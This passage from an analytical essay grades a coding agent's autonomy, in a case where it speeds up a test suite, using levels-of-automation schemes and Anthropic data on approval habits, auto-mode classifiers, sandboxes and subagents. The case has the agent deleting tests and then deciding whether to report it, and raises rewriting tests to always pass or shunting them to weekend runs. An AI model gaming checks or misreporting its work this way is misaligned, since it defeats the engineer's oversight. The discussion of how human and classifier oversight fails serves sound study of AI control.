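| Whether to speed up the suite | The engineer decided before the session began | 1 |
| Which remedy to use | The agent offered two, and the engineer chose one | 3, though the agent then did the work |
| Whether to install the package | The agent proposed it and waited for approval | 5 |
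| How to rewrite each test | The agent edited the files, and the screen showed each change | 7 |
| How to divide the work among helpers | The agent decided, and a log recorded it | 8 |
| Whether to delete the two tests | The agent deleted them, then decided whether to mention it in its report | 9 |

The session has no single level. The average across its six decisions is 5.5, halfway between asking for approval and allowing time for a veto, which describes almost nothing that happened. The best reply to this objection is that the levels were always meant for single decisions, so each of the six should have its own.

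Grading single actions is practical even on a large scale. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a request by a model to use one tool, from customers who build their own products on its models. It had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Sending meeting reminders automatically averaged 7.6, and moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9. These scores are not Sheridan and Verplank's levels, although both scales run to 10. Anthropic left each score to Claude's general judgement and considers the scores useful only for comparing actions with each other.

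However, grading actions one at a time can miss a decision that takes many actions to carry out. Suppose the helpers move slow tests, one by one, into a group that runs only at weekends. Each edit is small and looks sensible, but together they leave the weekday suite checking very little. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own data. It could examine these tool calls only in isolation and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to.

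It is also unclear what counts as an action. Programmers usually let an agent edit a separate copy of the code and then submit the result as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared version. If the action is changing the copy, rewriting a test is at level 7. If the action is changing the shared version, rewriting a test is closer to level 4 or 5, because the new test is a suggestion until somebody accepts it.

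That lower grade is fair only if a person actually reviews the proposal. Amplifying, which publishes statistics on coding agents, sampled 268 agent-written pull requests that significant projects had accepted in the summer of 2026. Only 45.5 per cent had a human reviewer. The rate was 44.4 per cent for Claude Code and 79.5 per cent for GitHub Copilot, but a product's rate could be based on as few as ten pull requests, so the gap may mean little.

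### Approval out of habit

The level 5 entry for the software package assumes that the engineer thought about the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code. Partway through each session, one request for permission displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why refusals were rarer later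 in a session.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, takes over the user's job of checking the agent's commands. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic used this result to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. If the classifier lets the agent install the package, no person has a say in the decision, which moves it from level 5 to at least level 7. In this experiment, the higher level of automation gave better protection.

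### Who chooses the subtasks?

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages seem better suited to a long job because they don't require one grade for everything.

| Stage | What happened | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The agent read the code and timed the tests | High |
| Information analysis | The agent worked out why the tests were slow | High |
| Decision and action selection | The engineer set the goal and chose the remedy, and the agent decided nearly everything else | Mixed |
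| Action implementation | The agent made all the changes | High |

The three high grades would stay high under almost any settings, because the agent would still do the reading, diagnosing and typing even if the engineer had to approve every edit. The third stage is harder to grade because it includes every decision from choosing a remedy to naming a file.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how unevenly this stage can be automated. The study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (details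 such as which files to change and which commands to run).

Planning and execution decisions both belong to the third stage, since even an "execution" decision is a choice about what to do. A single figure for both would depend on how many of each there were. With the average shares, a person would make 45 per cent of all decisions in a session with ten of each kind, but only 25 per cent in a session with ten planning and ninety execution decisions. The person might have done the same amount of planning in both sessions.

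The third stage is also where the open-ended task causes the most trouble. The older schemes start with a task that somebody has already described, such as gripping an instrument, separating two aircraft or driving along a road. The engineer described only a result, so the agent had to work out the subtasks. Some possible subtasks, such as deleting every slow test, would make the suite twice as fast but defeat the purpose.

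A defender of the levels can reply that choosing a subtask is a decision that a person could make, so it can have a level too. Assigning levels this way works for describing a session afterwards, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to set the levels beforehand, because nobody knows yet which subtasks the agent will choose.

The designer could instead set a level for each type of action, which is roughly what permission rules do. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit files without approval while needing approval to install software. But one type of action can cover very different decisions. Correcting a spelling mistake and rewriting a test so that it always passes are both file edits.

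The engineer could also ask the agent for a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic describes this as moving the user's oversight from single steps to the overall strategy. The engineer could then reject a plan to move tests to the weekend without needing to notice the pattern in 50 separate edits. However, a plan covers only what the agent foresees, and the agent might not discover the two duplicate tests until its third hour.

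### The domain and the fallback

SAE J3016's questions also make sense for machines other than cars. The answers below assume the engineer uses auto mode, with a rule that the agent must ask before installing software.

| Question | Answer for the coding agent | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | Halving the suite's running time, by means the engineer has mostly left open | The engineer's instruction and the agent's choices |
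| Does a person have to supervise? | Not during routine work, but yes for sensitive changes | The settings and the developer's advice |
| What is the operational design domain? | Nobody has written one | Permissions and technical barriers provide part of one |
| Who performs the fallback? | The agent if it can safely stop, and otherwise a person | What the agent was doing at the time |
| Which level is it? | 2 for sensitive changes, 3 or 4 for the rest | All of the above |

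The first answer already differs from its counterpart in driving, where SAE's levels leave out the choice of destination. For the test suite, the goal seems to be the destination, and typing a line of code seems to be a manoeuvre. It is hard to say whether "share one database" is a manoeuvre or part of the route that the user plans. If it is part of the route, the agent has helped with work that SAE's levels leave out. If it is a manoeuvre, the task that the level grades includes most of the thinking in the project.

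A more practical problem is that the agent has no defined domain. The maker of a motorway driving feature can specify the roads and weather in which it works. The engineer just typed a request, and the agent will attempt almost anything a person can describe.

One reply is that permissions and restricted environments serve as a domain. Anthropic says that Claude Code's classifier treats the folder where the agent is working and the code repositories connected to it when the session starts as trusted, and everything else as external unless someone adds it to the trusted list. A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running commands, can also limit the files and networks that commands reach. The engineer could keep the agent inside the test folder, much as a taxi company keeps its cars in one part of a city.

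These limits work reliably only if software enforces them. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program enforces permission rules, while written instructions affect only what the model tries to do. An engineer who types "only change the tests" has therefore not prevented the model from changing other files. Enforced limits also take effort to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure them for each new capability.

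A boundary is only part of a domain, even if the agent always stays within it, because it limits what the agent can damage but doesn't specify what the agent can do well. The agent might stay inside the test folder and still do bad work there because the tests use an obscure programming language. For the agent to have a domain in SAE's sense, its developer would also have to say which languages, project sizes and kinds of job it can handle.

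The fallback depends on where the agent stops. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Suppose this happens while the engineer is asleep. If the agent has changed only its own copy of the code, it can wait until morning without harming anyone, like a driverless taxi that has pulled over. This resembles Level 4. But if it stops partway through changing the server that runs everyone's tests, other employees can't work until somebody repairs it. This is more like Level 3, except that nobody told the engineer to stay available.

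SAE would assign a level based on what the developer intended. Anthropic advises people to use auto mode when they trust the general direction of the work, but not as a replacement for their own review of sensitive operations. The user still has to supervise those operations, as at Level 2. Users also have to decide which operations are sensitive, and they may get this wrong.

### One product, several roles for its user

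Feng and colleagues made their scale for agents like this one, so one might expect it to fit best. The table shows the engineer's role under four of Claude Code's settings.

| Setting | What the engineer does | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Approves most edits and commands, although the agent plans the work | Operator (level 1) for approvals, consultant or approver (3 or 4) for planning |
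| Plan mode, then auto mode | Edits or rejects the plan, then leaves the agent to work | Collaborator or consultant (2 or 3), then approver (4) |
| Auto mode with a few compulsory requests | Approves only the actions on a list | Approver (4) |
| Permission checks switched off | Reads the report, but can interrupt and redirect the agent | Approver (4), or almost an observer (5) |

The first row doesn't fit any role well. The operator, as Feng and colleagues define the role, directs the work and approves each action, but in manual mode the agent can direct the work while the engineer only approves. The last row falls just short of level 5 because the engineer could type a correction at any time, even after hours of ignoring the screen.

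The engineer can also press two keys to change the setting while the agent is working. Many people don't use the default setting. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Staufer and colleagues had to deal with this variation when they assigned Feng and colleagues' levels to the products in their index. They used public information available at the end of 2025 and did not test how the agents behaved. A second annotator checked each entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, although only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The table lists the levels for four products.

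| Product | Level | Why it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 to 4 | The user can have it plan only, or approve its actions automatically |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | It browses by itself but asks before sensitive steps such as paying |
| Perplexity Comet, a web browser | 4 to 5 | It varies little, since the agent carries on without approval once it starts |
| HubSpot Breeze, for building business agents | 1 to 3, then 5 | A person configures the agent, which can later start work when data changes |

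Claude Code's range covers four of the five levels, so it barely narrows down the level of any particular session. Staufer and colleagues also describe ChatGPT's interface as running from level 1, for answering questions, to level 4, so whether the product starts at level 1 or 2 depends on whether ordinary conversation counts as using the agent. The levels for Breeze are more informative, because a business can learn from them that it may be closely involved in building an agent and then not involved at all in running it.

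The Claude Code entry also shows how quickly a level can become outdated. When Staufer and colleagues finished collecting data, new users had to approve edits and commands unless they changed the settings. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making auto mode the default, so new users now start much nearer the top of the same range.

### An agent that decides when to ask

An agent's settings don't fully determine the level of its decisions. In the case, no rule required the agent to ask which remedy the engineer preferred. If it had chosen one itself, the decision would have been at level 7 or 8 instead of level 3. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same settings might ask on one attempt and not on the next.

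Anthropic found that in a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic also had Claude classify its reasons for stopping. In 35 per cent of stops it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent it was clarifying a vague request. In both cases the user acts as a consultant. In another 12 per cent it needed a password or other access, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval. Here the user acts as an approver. Most of the remaining stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information. The agent can therefore move its user between levels 3 and 4 by asking a different kind of question.

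A system can be given a level even if that level changes during a task. In adaptive automation, the level changes to suit the situation or the operator's state. An air traffic system might start resolving conflicts by itself when the controller is overloaded, then return the job to the controller when traffic eases. In laboratory studies, researchers have switched a task between a person and a computer according to the person's brain activity. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed for such changes in their model.

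The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a level must be fixed, but it doesn't fully cover the coding agent. The designers of an adaptive system normally choose the rule for changing levels, such as having the computer take over when more than 15 aircraft are in the sector. An engineer can read this rule and know the level in any situation. The coding agent's tendency to ask comes largely from its training, and nobody can look up when it will ask, so researchers have to observe it over many sessions and estimate how often it does.

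Developers can still influence the tendency. Anthropic says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. So auto mode reduces human involvement both because the classifier replaces most requests for permission and because the agent asks fewer questions.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with about 750 sessions used fully automatic approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. They also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks. This behaviour doesn't obviously fit any of Feng and colleagues' levels, because a user who never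 approves anything but often interrupts has the settings of an approver or observer but acts like a collaborator.

Human involvement can appear to rise or fall with task complexity, depending on the measure. Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which suggests more involvement. But in Anthropic's sample of tool calls from its customers' products, 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both findings can be true, because a complex task may involve hundreds of actions and only a few questions. The samples also came from different products, and Claude, which did the classifying, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

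Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". If so, a level applies to a particular period of use, and someone has to measure it during that period. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one company's models, and the most detailed part comes from a single product that people use mainly for programming. Those results may not hold for other work, because people can more easily leave an agent alone with code that anyone can test than with a legal contract.

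### Helpers whose user is an AI

The three helper agents also make it difficult to assign a level. As Feng and colleagues use the term, the helpers' "user" is the main agent, because it requested their work. Claude Code has two kinds of helper, and the user's role differs between them.

The simpler kind is a subagent, which does one job and returns a result. According to Anthropic, Claude decides when to use one, and subagents generally lack the tool for asking the user a question. A subagent that rewrites 60 tests and returns only a summary seems close to level 5, with the main agent as its observer. But the engineer can still affect what it does, perhaps without knowing it exists, because Anthropic says that subagents inherit automatic approval if the engineer has turned it on for the main agent.

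The other kind, the teammate, is still experimental. Teammates can exchange messages with one another and with the main agent, and the engineer can write to them directly. Anthropic has made it impossible for one agent to consent on the engineer's behalf, so a teammate's requests for permission go to the engineer. The teammate's user, in Feng and colleagues' sense, is then the main agent that gave it the job, while its approver is the engineer.

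By contrast, when a teammate has to plan first, it sends its plan to the main agent for approval, but the program approves it immediately, without the main agent reading it. No person or AI decides whether to approve the plan, even though the sequence of messages looks like an agent submitting a plan, waiting for approval and continuing, as at level 3 or 4.

The best reply is to grade the whole team as one system, as with the chatbot that consults a medical agent. The engineer's role is then the same whether one agent rewrites 200 files or four agents rewrite 50 each. This requires dropping the part of Feng and colleagues' definition that allows an AI to be the user.

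Liu and colleagues' risk framework instead gives a team the highest risk tier of any agent in it. That is sensible if one reckless subagent could endanger the whole project, but it could also give odd results. If an assessor graded each subagent separately, one that could only read files might count as level 5, because nobody can redirect it, and put the entire team in the high-risk tier.

### Which placements hold

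The placements differ in how much they would change if someone repeated the job or described it in another way.

| Placement | How firm it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 for deciding to speed up the suite | Stable | The engineer chose the goal before the agent started |
| High automation of acquisition, analysis and implementation | Stable | The agent does this work under every setting |
| Level 5 for installing the package | Depends on settings | Without the rule, the agent could install it unasked |
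| The engineer's role on Feng and colleagues' scale | Depends on settings and behaviour | It changes with the mode and with the questions the agent asks |
| Level 3 for choosing the remedy | Depends on behaviour | On another attempt, the agent might not ask |
| SAE-style Level 2, 3 or 4 | Depends on settings and on what the agent is changing | Nobody has stated the full domain or fallback |
| Level 7, 8 or 9 for the agent's own decisions | Partly arbitrary | It depends on whether a screen, a log or a final report counts as informing the engineer |
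| The helpers' level | Arbitrary until someone decides who the user is | The main agent assigns the work, but the engineer may approve it |
| One level for the whole session | Arbitrary | The result depends on which decisions one counts and how one weights them |

An arbitrary placement can become usable if people agree on a convention. For example, a company could decide that only a message to the engineer counts as informing, and that an agent's level is the highest its settings allow. The coding agent would then be at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. This would be a cautious label for deciding who may use the agent, but it wouldn't show that the engineer had chosen the remedy.

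Osmani (2026) suggests in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* choosing a level for each task and asking what verification would justify it. For the test suite, counting the tests before and after would reveal deletions, but not tests that now always pass. The company could also plant bugs in a copy of its software and run both versions of the suite on it. If the 40-minute suite caught a bug that the 18-minute one missed, the agent would have saved time by checking less.
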